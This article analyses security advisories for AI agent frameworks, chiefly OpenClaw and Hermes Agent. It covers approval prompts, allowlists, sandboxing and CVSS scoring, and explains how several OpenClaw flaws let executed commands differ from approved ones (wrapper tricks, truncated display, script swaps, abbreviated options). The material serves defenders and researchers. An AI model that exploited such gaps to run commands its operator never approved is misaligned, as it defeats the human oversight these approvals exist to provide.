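# What Security Advisories in Open-Source Agent Frameworks Reveal About Human-in-the-Loop Failures

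## How agent frameworks ask for approval, and how their flaws are recorded

An agent framework is software that turns a language model's text output into actions such as shell commands, file edits and web requests, and carries them out with whatever access the user has on the machine. Models make mistakes, and attackers can plant instructions in the web pages and documents that models read, so most frameworks have safeguards on these actions. Some ask a person to approve an action before running it. Some limit which functions the model may call, and some run code in a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to keep the code from harming the host machine. Many frameworks combine these safeguards.

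The code that implements these protections sometimes has flaws. When someone finds a flaw in open-source software, the usual public record is an advisory, which describes the flaw, the affected versions and the fix. *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) collected the 35,774 advisories that GitHub, the code-hosting company, had reviewed by late September 2026. OpenClaw, an agent that people install on their own computers, had the most, with 629. The machine-learning library TensorFlow came second with 421. A large count may reflect close scrutiny and a habit of publishing as much as bad code, but it does provide a substantial written record of how these protections fail.

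### One tool call, from text to execution

Suppose a user asks an agent to run a project's test script and report whether the tests pass. The model outputs a tool call, a structured request for the framework to perform one action. The call specifies the command tool, the script and the folder to run it in.

The framework first parses the model's output to recover the request, and every later step is implicitly expected to look at that same request. In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the software around the model as a pipeline that includes a parser, a dispatcher that selects the tool, and a permission gate. Every stage has the full privileges of the user who launched the agent, so no internal boundary contains a mistake in any one stage. They also argue that an agent can be unsafe even when each component is correct. For instance, a permission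 gate doesn't help if the framework runs an add-on's setup code before the gate does its check.

The next step is tool gating, the rules for which functions the model may call and under what conditions. If the user has denied the command tool, this step blocks the test script. According to OpenClaw's documentation page *Sandbox vs tool policy vs elevated*, a denial always overrides a permission, and once a user lists any permitted tools, the framework blocks all others. This step assures the user that the model cannot call a function the user has ruled out.

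Then the framework looks for the command on an allowlist, a list of commands, tools or senders that may proceed without further permission. OpenClaw keeps one list of commands per agent, and an entry can cover a program with any arguments or only with particular ones. A command should run without a prompt only if the user chose to allow it in advance. Hermes Agent, made by the AI company Nous Research, uses a list of dangerous patterns instead. According to Nous Research's *Security* documentation, Hermes first applies a fixed blocklist that no setting can override, then the user's own deny rules, and then asks for approval only if the command matches a dangerous pattern. An ordinary test script would match no pattern and run without a prompt, whereas OpenClaw would ask first if it was set to ask about anything missing from its allowlist. Both designs could be described as asking before risky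 commands, but in Hermes a harmful command that the developers failed to foresee runs without a prompt.

If a prompt is due, code called the approval gate pauses the tool call until a person, or a rule that person set, allows it. The user sees the command and can allow it once, allow it from now on, or refuse. The user also needs binding, the guarantee that the action executed is exactly the action approved. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes an elaborate form of binding. The framework records the working directory, the exact arguments and the program's location, and for a script it also tries to tie the approval to the file. If the script changes after approval but before execution, OpenClaw refuses to run it. Its developers call this file binding "best-effort", and if the framework cannot identify exactly one file, it does not create the approved run.

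Answering "always" saves an approval that lets later calls run without a new prompt. The scope of that approval varies widely. In OpenClaw, it now covers the same command with the same arguments in the same folder. Entries from before version 2026.8.1 were not tied to a folder, and the upgrade deactivates them. In Hermes, a permanent entry can be the exact text of a command, a wildcard, or the key of an entire danger pattern, so a single entry can allow a whole class of commands, including in scheduled sessions that nobody is watching.

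An approval gate fails closed if it blocks the action when nobody answers, and fails open if it lets the action through. Both frameworks fail closed by default. Hermes denies the command after 300 seconds, and OpenClaw denies it when the prompt times out or no approval screen is reachable.

Whether a user sees an approval prompt depends on the settings. By default, OpenClaw runs commands on the user's own machine without requiring an allowlist match or asking for approval. Hermes defaults to a "smart" mode in which a second language model judges each flagged command, approves the low-risk ones, refuses the dangerous ones and passes only the uncertain ones to a person. An OpenClaw flaw that lets a command skip its prompt therefore harms users who turned prompts on, but not those on the default settings, who would not have been prompted anyway.

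The last two steps are choosing the execution backend and running the script. The backend is where the framework runs code, such as the local machine, a container or a remote server, and the user expects the script to run only there. OpenClaw checks its policy once more immediately before launch. The choice of backend can also affect much earlier steps. Hermes skips the danger patterns when it runs commands in a container, because it treats the container as the boundary.

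### Asking, restricting and containing

Approval prompts, tool restrictions and sandboxes do different jobs, though people often treat them as stronger and weaker forms of the same safeguard. An approval prompt asks a person about one action, tool restrictions determine which functions the model can call, and a sandbox limits what running code can reach. OpenClaw's developers found the difference between tool restrictions and sandboxes confusing enough to write a separate page about it, which also covers a third setting, "elevated", that lets commands run outside the ordinary sandbox.

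In both OpenClaw and Hermes, restrictions on file tools do not apply to shell commands. OpenClaw filters tools by name and does not inspect what a shell command does, so denying the file-writing tools does not make an agent read-only if it can still run shell commands. Nous Research similarly warns that Hermes's file-editing tools block access to stored credentials, but the terminal tool runs as the same user and can still reach them.

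How well a sandbox protects the host depends on the access its owner gives it. A container with write access to the project folder does not protect that folder. If the container can reach the control socket of Docker, the program that manages containers, it in effect controls the host.

Approval depends on the person giving it and on what that person sees. Once approved, a command can change any file that its permissions allow. Approval also does not separate one user from another. OpenClaw treats everyone authenticated to its gateway, the central process that receives requests, as a trusted operator, and its developers state that approvals are not an authorization boundary between users. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) cites a review of 290 public misuse reports across 13 frameworks, which found that users routinely have to choose between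 unrestricted file access and a workflow that keeps stopping for permission. Repeated requests cause fatigue, and a busy user will probably choose unrestricted access.

Rashidi's main complaint is that, among the 39 papers in the survey, those on isolation and those on access control test their designs against attackers but almost never against each other. This leaves little evidence on how much one protection makes up for the failure of another. Such evidence would help readers of advisories, because the same skipped approval prompt is a serious breach if the command runs on a laptop full of credentials but only a nuisance if it runs in an empty container.

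### How a flaw becomes public

A researcher normally reports the flaw to the maintainers privately, often through a form on the project's GitHub page. According to *Characterizing and Modeling the GitHub Security Advisories Review Pipeline* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026), GitHub then offers the maintainers a draft advisory in which to discuss the problem privately and a temporary private copy of the code in which to write the fix. The maintainers add the fix to the public code as a commit, a recorded change to the source, and it reaches users when they release a new version. They also publish the draft as a repository advisory, with an identifier beginning GHSA. These steps can happen on different days or in a different order.

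Many flaws also get a CVE number, which identifies a vulnerability across all databases. CVE Numbering Authorities, such as GitHub, issue the numbers. The record then goes into the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the US standards agency NIST.

GitHub staff then review the advisory for the company's central database. They match the flaw to the right package, compare the affected and fixed versions with the release history, and check the classification and score. Only reviewed advisories trigger Dependabot, the GitHub service that warns projects about vulnerable components. By August 2025, GitHub had reviewed 8.2 percent of the 288,604 advisories in the database. The rest had arrived automatically from the NVD, and many concern software outside the package registries that GitHub covers, so a missing review is weak evidence against an advisory.

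GitHub publishes its advisories in the Open Source Vulnerability (OSV) format, a machine-readable format for listing affected packages and versions. The public OSV database and various scanning tools then import them. A single OpenClaw flaw can therefore appear on the project's own page, in GitHub's database, the NVD, the OSV database and GitLab's separate collection, with slightly different details in each.

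GitHub fell behind on reviewing advisories in 2026. According to its *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records* (2026), private reports rose from about 550 a week in January to more than 3,000 a week for most of May. GitHub could not keep up, even though it published 1,560 reviewed advisories that month, over five times its usual output. For advisories first published on a project's own page, Segal and colleagues found that the median wait for a reviewed entry rose from 0.4 days in January to 41.4 days in September. A user who relied on automatic alerts in the autumn could have kept running a vulnerable version for six weeks after the maintainers announced the flaw.

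### Why one flaw has several scores and dates

Two labels describe a flaw's type and severity. CWE numbers identify the type of weakness. In an approval gate, CWE-862 (missing authorization) means there is no check, and CWE-863 (incorrect authorization) means the check gives the wrong answer. CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, rates severity from 0 to 10, and scores are grouped as low, medium, high or critical.

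The score is calculated from a list of answers called the vector. These record whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, how complex the attack is, what privileges it needs, whether a user has to do anything, and how much confidentiality, integrity and availability the victim loses. If a flaw is easy to exploit over a network without privileges and causes total loss of all three within the vulnerable program's own domain, CVSS 3.1 scores it 9.8 (critical) when no user has to act and 8.8 (high) when one does. The scores differ because the formula multiplies its exploitability term by 0.85 in the first case and by 0.62 in the second.

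Scorers may disagree about whether an approval flaw involves user interaction. If a person clicks "allow" on a prompt that displays the wrong command, one scorer may count the click as user interaction, while another may reason that the person never agreed to what ran. Both positions seem defensible, and they produce different severity levels for the same bug.

Scorers may also use different versions of the scoring system. GitHub's database accepts both 3.1 and 4.0, which calculate scores with different formulas. Until 15 April 2026, NIST also added its own NVD score to every CVE. It no longer does so routinely when the submitting authority has already supplied a score, a change it made after submissions grew by 263 percent between 2020 and 2025 (NIST, 2026). Older records may therefore show two scores where newer ones show one, and a missing NVD score on a recent flaw does not indicate how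 severe it is. When the CVE record, the maintainers' advisory and the commit history disagree about which versions are affected, GitHub's reviewers work out which is right, but the contradiction stays public until they finish.

A flaw can have several dates because each marks a different event. Segal and colleagues list separate fields for the first patched release, the repository advisory, the NVD record, the entry in GitHub's database and GitHub's review. None of these fields records when the researcher first wrote to the maintainers. That date is public only if somebody chooses to disclose it, which limits any attempt to measure how long a fix took.

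### Which software, and which questions

Open source here means that a framework's code is in a public repository, so anyone can compare the code before and after a fix. OpenClaw and Hermes Agent meet this definition. So do PraisonAI and CrewAI, two Python frameworks for running teams of agents, and Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's library for building agents into other software. Zhang and colleagues distinguish complete programs, which an ordinary user installs and which run with that user's privileges, from libraries, where a developer builds the surrounding application and decides what it may do. With a library, it is harder to say who was responsible for a missing check.

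A few closed products, including Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, appear only for comparison. Rashidi confirmed two vulnerabilities in Claude Code against the NVD, with scores of 8.8 and 7.5. The first let the program run a project's code before the user had accepted the dialog asking whether to trust the project. The second let data leave the machine before the user had confirmed trust. Anthropic has fixed both.

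Four questions apply to every case: what the check examined, what actually ran, what the fix changed, and whether a related path stayed open.

GitLab carries a summary of a flaw in OpenClaw's Mac application, which asked for confirmation when a request arrived through a link. The dialog displayed only the first 240 characters of the message, but the application executed the whole message once the user clicked to confirm. A user could therefore approve a long message after seeing only part of it.

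The third question matters because a fix can either reject the reported input or remove the condition that made it dangerous. In another OpenClaw flaw from the same collection, the program built a shell command from text containing credential data. The maintainers stopped using a shell there and passed the data as a literal argument, which protects against every input on that path, not only the reported one.

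In the fourth case, OpenClaw required a specific permission from any client that tried to approve a pending command through a direct request. But a chat command reached the same operation through an internal client with higher privileges, so a user without the permission could approve commands that way. The chat command was a sibling path, a second route through the code that reaches the same sensitive operation and needs the same check. A patch that stops the reported case but leaves a sibling path unchecked is incomplete, even if the advisory lists the flaw as corrected.

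## OpenClaw: when the command approved was not the command that ran

OpenClaw first appeared in November 2025 as Clawdbot. In January 2026 it became Moltbot and then OpenClaw. People message it through apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, and it can browse the web, edit files and send email on their behalf. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, reported in *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* that OpenClaw collected over 85,000 GitHub stars in about a week.

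OpenClaw splits the work of running a command between two programs, which can be on different machines. The gateway receives messages, applies the rules on tools and holds commands awaiting approval. The node host runs commands on a device the user has paired with the gateway, such as a Mac. The gateway sends an approval request to the operator, OpenClaw's term for the person who controls the installation. If the operator allows the command, the gateway forwards it to the node host. On a Mac, the node host passes the command to OpenClaw's desktop application, which applies the Mac's own approval settings and runs it.

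People read a command as a line of text, but an operating system receives it as a list of separate strings, the program name followed by its arguments. The program also starts in a particular folder with a set of environment variables, named settings that can change what it does. The line of text on an approval screen may leave some of this out.

### The gap between checking and running

Suppose a user keeps recipes in a folder, and an agent asks to run a script that sorts them alphabetically. The user opens the script, sees that it is harmless and approves it. Before the script runs, a file-syncing service replaces it with a newer version that sorts by cooking time. The framework checks that the script's name matches the name on the approval, then runs the new version, which puts the recipes in an order the user never agreed to.

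Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. The program checks something, it changes, and the program then acts as if the check still held. The usual fix is to check again immediately before acting and stop if anything has changed.

An approval can also go wrong when nothing changes between approval and execution. If the framework makes one version of a request to display and another to execute, the two can differ from the start. Checking the displayed version a second time does not catch the difference. The framework has to keep one record and use it for the display, the check and the execution.

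OpenClaw now uses both remedies. According to the documentation shipped with version 2026.6.9, it prepares a single plan for each command on a node and stores the plan with the approval. After the operator decides, the gateway sends the stored plan and ignores any later edits from the caller. If the caller has changed the command, the folder, the agent or the session, the gateway refuses to forward the command. Five advisories from 2026 describe cases where the machine still ran something other than what the operator approved.

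### Five mismatches

In versions up to 2026.2.24, OpenClaw identified an approved command by its displayed text, which had the spaces around each argument trimmed, but it executed the untrimmed arguments. The program that ran could therefore differ from the one the approver saw, according to OSV's *GHSA-hwpq-rrpf-pgcq* (2026), a copy of the maintainers' advisory published on 2 March. The maintainers say an attacker would need to be able to influence the arguments and to obtain or reuse a matching approval. Version 2026.2.25 fixed the flaw. The advisory links to the corrected code without describing it, but later documentation lists the exact arguments among the things an approval covers, so OpenClaw presumably no longer identifies a command by its displayed text alone.

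Approving a command's exact arguments is not enough when one of them is a file name, because the file's contents can change while the name stays the same. The maintainers' first fix, on 7 March, tied approvals to the contents of shell scripts and of scripts for a few other interpreters, the programs that run code directly from a file. A maintainer's review the next day found that the fix had missed two popular interpreters, according to GitLab's entry for the flaw. A fix on 9 March covered them, and the entry describes it as complete.

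OSV's *GHSA-qc36-x95h-7j53* (2026), dated 13 March, describes the same gap in further script runners. OpenClaw took a snapshot of the script only if the interpreter was on a fixed list. For other interpreters it had no snapshot to compare, so it skipped the final check and ran whatever the file then contained. The flaw affected installations that relied on node approvals to guarantee that a script had not changed. To exploit it, someone had to alter the script after the operator approved it.

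The fix in version 2026.3.11 extended the list of known interpreters. It also changed the rule for anything the list might miss, so that OpenClaw refuses to run a script it cannot tie to exactly one file. Some legitimate commands will fail as a result, but that seems a reasonable tradeoff, since the list will always lag behind the interpreters people use. The protection is still limited because scripts often load other files, and OpenClaw's *Security trust model* states that approvals do not model every way an interpreter can load code. The developers recommend sandboxes and separate hosts to anyone who needs a strong boundary.

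Shell wrappers, which are commands that start a shell (the program that interprets typed commands) and hand it another command to run, caused the next mismatch. According to *OpenClaw*, the security company Corgea's copy of advisory GHSA-2j8v-hwgc-x698, OpenClaw could approve a wrapper's arguments in one form and then rebuild them in another for execution, so the form that ran might never have gone through the allowlist. The maintainers say the flaw affects only installations where the feature is on and reachable, and that its practical impact depends on the configuration and on whether less trusted input can reach that path. Until they could install version 2026.5.18, operators were to require explicit approval for shell wrappers and avoid permanent allowlist entries for commands that use them.

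A change intended to harden approvals had caused a closely related flaw earlier in the year. GitLab's *GHSA-h3rm-6x7g-882f* (2026) describes how version 2026.3.1 rewrote the arguments of shell wrappers in a way that altered what they did, so the operator could approve one command and the machine could run a different local script. Any rewriting after approval carries this risk, even if it is meant to make the command safer. OpenClaw can avoid it by rewriting the command first and then asking the operator to approve the result.

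Version 2026.5.18 also fixed GHSA-xww8-gqvh-92x9, a flaw in the approval screen. According to GitLab's *GHSA-xww8-gqvh-92x9* (2026), OpenClaw shortened very long commands on the screen but executed the full text. An approver could read a harmless beginning and approve an ending that never appeared. Corgea reports that, according to the maintainers, the flaw could be exploited only if approvals were on and an authenticated caller could submit a command long enough to be shortened. People without access to the gateway gained nothing from the flaw. The maintainers advised users who could not upgrade immediately to avoid approving unusually long commands.

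The confirmation dialog in OpenClaw's Mac application had the same fault. In both places the stored and executed commands were identical, so comparing them would have found nothing wrong, but the person approving the command had not been shown all of it. To close this gap, a framework has to display the whole command or decline to ask for approval when it cannot.

The last of the five, GHSA-8f46-3xx3-8c9m, became public on 30 June. VulnCheck's *OpenClaw < 2026.6.5 Authorization Bypass via Node Exec Approvals* (2026), the official CVE record, explains that a less trusted caller could store or execute actions beyond what the approval permitted, but only if the gateway and node environments were configured differently. In an assessment added in July, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no known exploitation and judged that attacks would be hard to automate.

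OpenClaw's maintainers had dealt with environment-variable defects at least twice before. OSV's *GHSA-hjvp-qhm6-wrh2* describes approvals that a caller could reuse with changed environment variables, with a fix planned for version 2026.2.26. In OSV's *GHSA-98ch-45wp-ch47* (2026), the approval and execution code processed variable names differently, so an approval could omit variables that the host would still apply. Version 2026.4.2 fixed this. All three separate defects let a command run in a different environment from the one approved.

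The published descriptions of the flaws involving shell wrappers, the shortened display and environments name the corrected version but do not explain the code change. An operator can learn from them which version to install, but not whether the maintainers repaired one function or changed a rule that applies everywhere.

### How severe the five were

Each flaw affected every version before the fix. The scores come from several databases, including Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-27156* (2026) for the script flaw. The scores for the shell wrappers come from GitLab's *GHSA-2j8v-hwgc-x698* (2026) and Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-53822* (2026), a copy of the CVE record. For the trimmed spaces, GitLab's *GHSA-hwpq-rrpf-pgcq* (2026) gives a very different score from OSV.

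| What differed | Advisory | Fixed in | CVSS 3.1 | CVSS 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed text and raw arguments | GHSA-hwpq-rrpf-pgcq | 2026.2.25 | 4.8 (OSV), 8.8 (GitLab) | 5.7 (OSV) |
| Script contents | GHSA-qc36-x95h-7j53 | 2026.3.11 | 8.0 (Positive Technologies) | none listed |
| Rebuilt arguments | GHSA-2j8v-hwgc-x698 | 2026.5.18 | 8.8 (GitLab) | 8.7 (Lutra Security) |
| Shortened display | GHSA-xww8-gqvh-92x9 | 2026.5.18 | 8.0 (GitLab) | none listed |
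| Gateway and node environments | GHSA-8f46-3xx3-8c9m | 2026.6.5 | 8.8 (VulnCheck) | 7.7 (VulnCheck) |

The two CVSS 3.1 scores for the trimmed-spaces flaw differ because they are based on different assumptions. The lower score is for a complex attack that requires user action and affects only integrity. The higher score is for an easy attack that requires no user action and causes a total loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. The lower score seems more accurate about the difficulty of the attack, since exploiting the flaw required a matching approval and control over the arguments. But the higher score seems more accurate about the damage, since an unexpected program running with the user's access can read and delete files as well as alter them. Combining the difficulty ratings from the lower score with the damage ratings from the higher one gives 7.1, which is in the high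 band.

The weakness labels are also inconsistent. Of the five flaws, only the shell-wrapper flaw has a label that mentions time of check, and only in the CVE record. GitLab files the same flaw under improper access control. A database search for time-of-check flaws in OpenClaw will therefore miss most of the cases in which the executed command differed from the approved one.

### Whom OpenClaw trusts

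OpenClaw's maintainers judge reports against a written account of whom the software trusts. Under the *Security Policy*, in a copy from March 2026, anyone who can edit OpenClaw's configuration files is in effect a trusted operator, as is anyone authenticated to the gateway. Add-ons the operator installs are trusted as much as other code on the machine. Pairing a device lets the operator run commands on it. OpenClaw is designed for one user per gateway, and the developers tell people who do not trust one another to run separate gateways under separate system accounts or on separate machines. By September, their documentation also listed a team whose members all trust each other as a supported setup.

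The policy does not extend this trust to the language model. The developers assume that outside text can manipulate the model, and they rely on authentication, tool rules, sandboxing and approvals to limit what a manipulated model can do.

The maintainers therefore close many reports without changing any code. They do not consider it a flaw if one operator can read another's conversations on a shared gateway, if an installed add-on can run commands, or if commands run directly on the host because the sandbox is off. They reject reports of prompt injection (planting instructions in text that a model reads) unless the instructions get past one of the protections. They ask researchers to supply a working demonstration and to state that the report does not depend on hostile operators sharing a gateway. The policy cites the volume of findings from AI-generated scans as a reason for requiring vetted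 reports.

The five flaws counted because the policy relies on approvals as one of its protections. In the advisory on trimmed spaces, the maintainers repeat that they do not support hostile users on a shared gateway, but explain that the finding is still valid because it breaks the operator's approval. They give a more general version of this reasoning in the advisory on shell wrappers, where operators and add-ons remain trusted unless something crosses a separate boundary, such as approvals or allowlists.

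The policy also calls approvals "guardrails" that reduce accidental execution and do not separate users. An approval can fit that description and still be a boundary between the model and the operator, which the model crosses if it gets a different command past the operator. Approvals do not separate operators from each other because all operators have equal authority over the gateway.

The script flaw is harder to reconcile with the policy. The policy excludes reports that require write access to trusted local files, such as the configuration folder and the agent's memory files, yet the script flaw required someone to change a file on disk. The maintainers accepted it anyway, without giving a reason. A plausible reason is that an agent can often edit files itself, and the policy treats the model as untrusted. If the model could rewrite a script after the operator had approved it, the approval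 would offer little protection against the model.

The distinction between operator and model also affects severity. In OSV's *GHSA-48wf-g7cp-gr3m*, about an allowlist flaw from February, the maintainers chose a medium rating because the flaw bypassed a safety control but did not break authentication. In OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026), from May, they kept a high rating for a flaw that only the owner's agent could reach, because the model is not a trusted party. The second argument seems better for approvals, because a rating based only on authentication breaches will understate the severity of any flaw whose likely source is a manipulated model that is already authenticated.

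### The dispute over that line

The maintainers have a good case for their position. OpenClaw is a personal assistant whose operator can already run any command on the machine, so a report that the operator can also do so through OpenClaw does not show any gain for an attacker. The maintainers have no budget for paid reports, and they would soon run out of time if they had to treat every such finding as a vulnerability. A written policy also helps users learn what they should not rely on. A company that wants to keep its employees' agents separate can learn from it that a shared gateway will not do this, which is more useful than weak separation that looks strong.

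The objection is that people also use OpenClaw in other ways. Its developers acknowledge that when several people can message the same agent, such as in a shared Slack workspace, each of them can steer it within its permissions. They also write in their documentation that in most failures, someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked. Such a failure crosses no documented boundary, so it produces no advisory. The advisories therefore leave out what the developers regard as the most common kind of failure, and a user who judges OpenClaw's safety by them will underestimate the risk.

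The defaults add to this problem. OpenClaw leaves approval prompts off unless the user turns them on, and the March policy also has the sandbox off by default. The developers call the absence of prompts an intentional choice for a single trusted operator. But if the model is untrusted and approvals are one of the main protections against it, a default installation lacks that protection. Singapore's technology and media regulator, IMDA, warned in a case study that OpenClaw has limited built-in security controls and that users should be prepared to add guardrails themselves. That advice is sensible for a company with security staff but less realistic for the individuals this personal assistant was designed for.

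The advisories are also hard to reconcile with a single level of trust. The CVE record for the environment flaw describes less trusted callers exceeding their approved permissions, but the policy treats every authenticated caller as a trusted operator. The September documentation describes named roles that limit what each teammate's connections can do, but it presents them as aids to collaboration that do not isolate users from one another. OpenClaw's users evidently want degrees of trust, and its developers have begun to provide them, without promising that the limits will stop an attacker.

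The maintainers' rule is a reasonable way to sort reports but a poor measure of how much harm an installation could suffer. The five flaws matter either way. Operators who turned approvals on had changed the default settings so that they could decide whether each command ran, and in these versions the command that ran could still differ from the one they had approved.

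## OpenClaw: saved approvals and lists of allowed commands

An agent working on a software project may run the same tests forty times in an afternoon, and answering "always" to an approval prompt spares the user most of the later ones. OpenClaw saves that answer in a file on the machine that runs the commands and checks later requests against the file before deciding whether to ask.

Unlike one-time approvals, saved approvals require OpenClaw to decide whether a new command is the same as one the user allowed earlier. Between February and June 2026, its maintainers repeatedly had to repair how it made that decision.

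### What a saved approval has to record

If a user answers "always" to a command that deletes one temporary file, and the saved approval records only the program, it covers deleting any file. The approval also needs to record the arguments and the directory, because the same file name can refer to a different file in another folder. It needs a duration too, since a user who allowed the command for an afternoon's cleanup may not want it to run unprompted six months later. The program's name isn't enough to identify it, because two different programs can have the same name. If the record is too loose on any of these points, one approval can cover later calls that the user never saw, as also happened with PraisonAI's approval cache.

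In June, each OpenClaw entry specified a program and optional limits on its arguments, but no directory or expiry date, according to the documentation shipped with version 2026.6.9. Each entry also kept the text of the approved command and the time of its last use, apparently for the user's reference. If one entry limited a program's arguments and another entry for the same program did not, the second could still allow a command that the first would not.

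OSV's *CVE-2026-53853* (2026) describes a flaw that let callers on Linux and macOS run a permitted program with arguments that the user's allowlist entry ruled out. Version 2026.5.12 fixed the flaw.

### The wrapper and the program inside it

Wrappers are programs that start other programs. Some stop a task after a set time, some run it at low priority, and others keep it running after the user logs out. If an agent asks to run a project's tests through a wrapper that limits their running time, the first program in the command is the wrapper, but a user who answers "always" presumably means to approve the tests.

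According to OSV's *GHSA-6j27-pc5c-m8w8* (2026), in OpenClaw versions up to 2026.2.21-2, an "always" answer to a wrapped command could save an approval for the wrapper instead of the program it started. A different program started through the same wrapper could then run without a prompt. The flaw affected both the gateway and the node host. GitLab's *GHSA-jj82-76v6-933r* (2026) describes the same mistake in the allowlist check, which treated the wrapper as the program about to run.

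Starting with version 2026.2.22, when a command used one of five named wrappers, OpenClaw saved the location of the program inside it. If OpenClaw could not safely identify that program, it saved nothing, so it would ask the user again next time. The maintainers advised users who had not yet upgraded to set OpenClaw to ask about every command or to block all commands. Asking every time works because OpenClaw then ignores saved approvals.

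The repair lasted one release because OpenClaw did not recognise two other programs as wrappers. Each bundles dozens of small tools, including a shell, into a single file. OpenClaw saved the approval for the whole bundle as if it were an ordinary program, so the approval covered whatever the shell inside was later told to run. The maintainers checked the affected versions on 24 February, according to GCVE's *GHSA-GWQP-86Q6-W47G* (2026), a copy of GitHub's entry held in a vulnerability database run from Luxembourg. Version 2026.2.23 made OpenClaw recognise the two bundles and save nothing when it could not determine what was inside. GitHub published its entries for this flaw and the previous one ten minutes apart on 2 March.

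GitHub rated the bundle flaw moderate, assuming only a limited loss of integrity. VulnCheck rated it 7.1 (high) in *OpenClaw < 2026.2.23*, assuming a serious loss. VulnCheck's assumption seems more realistic, since the flaw could let an arbitrary command run without the user's approval.

### When the check and the program read options differently

Checking the program inside a wrapper does not help if the check parses the command differently from the wrapper. OSV's *GHSA-796m-2973-wc5q* (2026), published on 3 March, describes this flaw in OpenClaw, which worked out which program a wrapper would start, checked that program against its rules, and then ran the original command. Because the check did not account for how the wrapper handled one of its own options, OpenClaw could approve a harmless text utility while the machine ran something else. An attacker would need some influence over the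 command, for instance through prompt injection.

The fix in version 2026.2.23 made OpenClaw prepare one list of arguments and use it for both the check and the run. OpenClaw also began to block wrappers whose options change the meaning of what follows. This is a stronger repair than making the check recognize one more option, but it did not remove every mismatch between what OpenClaw checks and what it runs. On 9 March, GitLab's *GHSA-r6qf-8968-wj9q* (2026) described a case in which the approval check stopped looking through nested wrappers one layer too early, while the code that prepared the command continued to the shell inside.

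Another set of flaws involved OpenClaw's "safe" programs. These small utilities, which do things like count words or extract table columns, can run without an allowlist entry because they are supposed to process only the text passed to them. GitLab's *GHSA-xvhf-x56f-2hpp* (2026), dated 18 February, describes a flaw in which OpenClaw checked the arguments before a shell expanded them. The shell could then turn a harmless-looking argument into the name of a local file, which the utility would read. OpenClaw now makes the system treat those arguments as literal text.

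OpenClaw needed several fixes for the utility that sorts lines of text. OSV's *GHSA-4685-c5cp-vp95* (2026), from 19 February, concerned options that let the utility write files. OSV's *GHSA-vmqr-rc7x-3446* (2026) concerned an option that starts a helper program. The maintainers blocked that option in version 2026.2.22, but they blocked only the full spelling, and the utility also accepts shortened option names. According to OSV's *GHSA-3c6h-g97w-fg78* (2026), a shortened name could get past the check and let the command run without approval.

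The February block was therefore an incomplete fix. Version 2026.2.23 expands shortened option names before checking them, and rejects any unknown or ambiguous long option. The second change matters more, because OpenClaw no longer treats an option as safe just because it is missing from the list of dangerous ones.

### One flaw with scores of 8.8 and 9.9

CVE-2026-28363 is the same flaw as GHSA-3c6h-g97w-fg78. The CVE record, reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2026-28363* (2026), describes the same fault in the same versions and cites only that GitHub advisory. MITRE, the US non-profit that runs the CVE programme, scored the flaw 9.9 (critical). The National Vulnerability Database scored it 8.8 (high), as did the maintainers in their advisory.

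The two vectors differ only in scope, which records whether the damage extends beyond what the flawed component has authority over. NVD chose "unchanged", so the exploitability and impact scores add up to 8.71, which CVSS 3.1 rounds up to 8.8. MITRE chose "changed", which raises both scores slightly, for a total of 9.16. When scope is changed, the formula also multiplies the total by 1.08, giving 9.89, which rounds up to 9.9.

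NVD's answer seems better because OpenClaw already runs commands with the user's access, so a command that skips its prompt can do no more than it could with approval. Neither score reflects how few installations the flaw could affect. It affected only installations that used allowlist mode, prompted for anything not on the list, and had a user who had added the sorting utility to the safe programs, which don't include it by default. Under CVSS 3.1, scorers should assume the vulnerable settings, so a flaw can get a critical score even if most users never had it.

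GitHub's database also listed the flaw twice. OSV's *GHSA-7977-c43c-xpwj* (2026) is a copy of the entry that GitHub created from the CVE record on 27 February, with the 9.9 score. The maintainers' advisory was added as a separate entry on 3 March, with a score of 8.8. The second entry gives an NVD publication date of 11 March, almost two weeks after CVE-2026-28363 reached the NVD, so the flaw may also have a second CVE number. Anyone counting OpenClaw's critical vulnerabilities from these databases could easily count one bug twice.

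### A skill known only by name

Skills are add-ons that give an agent instructions for a task and sometimes programs to carry it out. OpenClaw has a setting, off by default, that allows programs belonging to known skills without separate entries in the list of allowed commands. The developers describe it as a convenience for setups where the gateway and the node trust each other, and advise anyone who wants strict control to leave it off.

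With the setting on, OpenClaw could run a different program without a prompt if it had the same file name as a skill's program. GitLab's *GHSA-7ff8-xjh3-mgh6* (2026), dated 3 March, explains that OpenClaw compared only the file name with the skill list, so a program in another folder could match. Version 2026.2.23 fixed the flaw, though the published description does not explain how.

The June documentation draws the distinction that was missing here for ordinary allowlist entries. An entry that gives only a program's name matches when the system finds the program through its usual search folders, but not when a request points to a particular file. To trust one particular copy of a program, the user has to enter its full location.

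### The wrapper problem returns

The maintainers had fixed saved approvals for wrappers in two consecutive February releases. On 31 March, OSV's *GHSA-6pfc-6m7w-m8fx* (2026) reported another wrapper that OpenClaw did not recognize, so answering "always" again saved approval for the wrapper rather than the program inside it. Version 2026.3.28 fixed this, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-41390* (2026). OSV's *CVE-2026-41380* (2026) describes a closely related fault, fixed in the same release, in which the saved approval applied to a program that only passed the command along.

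In May the maintainers addressed the opposite mistake. When OpenClaw checks the program inside a wrapper, it may ignore the wrapper itself, and some wrappers have effects of their own. The check can therefore be wrong even when it identifies the inner program correctly. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-53848* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes commands whose wrappers could do things the allowlist entry was not meant to permit. Version 2026.5.26 fixed this flaw, which has a low CVSS 4.0 score of 2.3.

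The next advisory, GHSA-3fp5-v549-9v66, became public on 30 June. It involved another wrapper, flock, which locks a file while a command runs so that two tasks do not change the file at once. The CVE record, VulnCheck's *OpenClaw < 2026.6.9 Authorization Bypass via flock wrapper* (2026), states broadly that less trusted callers could get around the link between a saved approval and its command. OpenClaw's *Changelog* is clearer about the fix, which ties an "always" answer to the wrapped command, as the maintainers had done for five other wrappers in February.

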